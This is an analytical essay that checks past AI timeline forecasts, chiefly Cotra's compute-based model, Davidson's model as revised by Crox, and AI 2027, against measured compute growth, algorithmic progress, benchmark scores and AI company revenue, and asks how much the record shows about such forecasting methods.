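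*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The estimated speedup of AI research was also well below the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

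The 65% pace also implies a later date for superintelligence. In the scenario, AI progresses from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The end of that year was 2.7 years away when the authors published, and the same progress at 65% of the pace would take 4.2 years, until mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they expect this transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment assumes that one pace applies to everything, although their grades range from well behind schedule to slightly ahead.

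### Davidson's model with new numbers

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model, which had put full automation of the economy at around 2040. He made two changes.

The first change was to the growth rate of effective compute, which was about 2.5x a year in the original settings. Epoch AI had since measured growth of 4–5x a year in training compute and 3x a year in algorithms, or about 12x a year combined.

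The second change was to the compute required for full automation, which Davidson had assumed to be 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox instead started from the best models of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, which put the requirement at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times lower than before.

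| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, mean of three scenarios | About 2030 |

The last row averages a central scenario (2027–28), an aggressive one (2026) and a conservative one (2035) that includes a serious slowdown in compute growth.

Alexander's essay reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers, but it omits Crox's second change, the 2.5% figure. The measured growth rates alone are a large correction, bringing the date forward about five years to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the 2.5% figure, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data.

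In Crox's central scenario, the revenue of leading AI companies grows three- to tenfold in 2025. It actually grew about fivefold. In the same scenario, developers train the best models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, whereas the one-gigawatt site in Nesov's schedule for that year costs $45 billion. Crox has since agreed that data centres will cost more than he assumed. In his conservative scenario, data centres cost only about $15 billion in 2035, but the largest sites already cost more than that. In his aggressive scenario, AI can do every job by the end of 2026, and there is no sign of this happening.

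### Which of Cotra's rates was wrong?

Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to underestimating algorithmic progress. In his account, she and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of compute, but expected algorithms to improve 1.3x a year when they actually improved 3x. He puts their expected growth in effective compute at 3.6x a year, compared with the 10.7x that Epoch AI's data imply.

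The 3.6x figure is too high for Davidson and fits only the early years of Cotra's forecast. The next table shows the comparison redone with their own assumptions and the estimates from earlier sections.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.2x | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.4x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.4x |
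| Length of training runs | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled | 1.07x |
| Training compute | 2.9x | 1.9x | 2.0x | 3.6x |
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.24x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.8x | 2.4x | 2.5x | 10.7x |

Davidson's 1.06x is what remains of a 2.5x total after accounting for his other settings, and the measured 1.07x for run length is also a remainder. Cotra's projected spending rises steeply until 2025 and much more slowly afterwards, so her expected growth falls from 3.8x to 2.4x. The essay's 3.6x may describe the years up to 2025, or it may be a mistake, since 3.6x is also the measured growth of training compute alone.

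For 2020 to 2025, the table supports Alexander. Measured effective compute grew 2.8 times as fast each year as Cotra's path, and algorithms account for about 80% of that gap on a log scale. After 2025, Cotra's spending assumption matters much more. The next calculation starts from her forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. Its fixed threshold is her median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor, which is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

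| Rates used | Threshold reached |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year from 2020 | Late 2032 |
| Training compute grows 3.6x a year after 2025 | 2036 |
| Both changes | Late 2030 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes about 12 of the 14 years between the first and last rows, so Alexander is right that this one change would have brought the forecast close to current ones. But the third row shows that slower growth in spending would also make a large difference. It is too early to say that her figure of 1.4x for later years is wrong. It looks too low for 2026, and OpenAI's plans imply growth of about 1.65x a year until 2030.

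### Does one bad input condemn the method?

Alexander finds the result encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers brings a six-year-old model into agreement with current forecasts. His critics draw the opposite conclusion. One compares the method to a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if nobody understands one of the quantities, the whole answer is worthless. On this view, the hard part was always estimating the compute that transformative AI needs, and averaging several poorly grounded guesses only hides the problem.

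Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was off by a factor of 2.3 a year. An error of that size would be harmless in a Fermi estimate, but over five years it compounded to a factor of about 65.

Nothing so far shows whether Cotra's estimate of the requirement was right. One reader of Hadshar's comparison said that Cotra's model gives a median of around 2030 if he replaces only her distribution of requirements with one he finds reasonable. So two separate corrections to the model give the same date, but they can't both be right. This is because effective compute reaches about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start of 2030 at Cotra's growth rates, but Grok 4's training run had already passed that in 2025 if algorithms improve 3x a year.

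The corrected date of 2030 therefore doesn't yet show that the method works. Crox and Alexander chose the new rates after seeing how 2020 to 2025 had gone. The forecasts that agree with the new date rest on much of the same data, so their agreement adds little support.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten also worried that social pressure might have determined Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed another assumption to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. In fact, she also knew of Grace's 2013 study of six fields, but it suggested a similar or slightly slower pace.

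His reply holds up for that input. If Cotra had used the unadjusted image recognition rate of 1.7x a year, the threshold date in the calculation above would move from 2044 to 2039, still well after 2030. The reader correctly answered that her 2022 update brought the date forward to 2040 through about five other changes, so she could move the date without changing that input. But she published the update before ChatGPT came out, and so before the largest shift in opinion. Motives are hard to test in either direction, and a forecaster who wants to avoid the suspicion can publish the inputs before calculating the date.

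Critics and defenders also disagree about reasoning models. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make compute projections irrelevant. Alexander sees only a modest bend in the trend around 2024, while a critic calls reasoning models exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The evidence favours a position in between. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rose much faster than training compute, so the compute forecast missed something important. But developers still needed enormous compute to use the new approach, and spending grew faster than ever.

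### Benchmark forecasts over the same years

Early forecasts of benchmark scores were also too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The actual scores fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' probability distributions.

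Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

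Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is only weak support for extrapolating AI benchmarks, because most of the questions weren't about AI. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

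Recent one-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom were early in their careers and expected advanced AI soon.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
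| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was half the actual figure, partly because its starting point was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With the correct year-end figure of about $6.4 billion, the 3x growth that many respondents expected would have given $19 billion, which is still far too low. This error is serious for a model in which revenue pays for compute, because its forecast of compute spending would also be too low.

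Cotra came third in the survey. She is evidently good at forecasting AI a year ahead, but her long-range date had still gone wrong. This suggests that skill at short-range forecasting offers limited protection against a bad growth rate that compounds for decades. In the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on the year's questions. In the XPT, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risks.

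Extending the trend in METR's time horizon would have given estimates that were too low. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours in December and about five hours in April 2026. The longest horizons METR measured were around six and 17 hours, though it considers the 17-hour figure unreliable. Doubling every four months, as some forecasters now assume, gives 4.6 and 9.1 hours. Even forecasters who ignore compute have to choose which years of the trend to extend.

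These scores cover different questions and periods, so they don't show which method is better. The benchmark forecasts were for one to three years ahead, while Cotra's compute forecast was for five. *AI 2027* comes closest to a direct comparison because it forecast both compute and capability for the same year. Total compute kept pace with its scenario but several measures of capability fell behind it, so knowing the amount of compute in advance would not have corrected its benchmark forecasts.

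### How much the record can settle

The forecasts are not fully independent. Davidson built on Cotra's model, Crox revised Davidson's, and Hadshar judged the superforecasters' inputs by running them through Cotra's. Epoch AI supplied most of the measurements for all of them, so an error in its cost estimates would affect nearly every score. GPT-4.5, for example, plausibly cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The superforecasters were too low by a factor of four to 34 across that range. If the cost was $1.2 billion, Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was slightly too low instead of too high by a factor of two.

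Forecasters also revise their inputs, which makes their forecasts harder to score. Cotra's 2020 and 2022 price figures differ almost tenfold, and a critic or defender can choose whichever suits their case. The fair test is to score the first published version and treat later ones as new forecasts with shorter horizons.

Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI have barely been tested. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which, after five years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This exceeds the 10²⁸ median of her lifetime anchor, and transformative AI hasn't arrived. That counts against the anchor, but she had given it only 5% of the weight and a wide distribution. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7x a year, it will reach the median of the short-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, in late 2027 and that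 of the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030.
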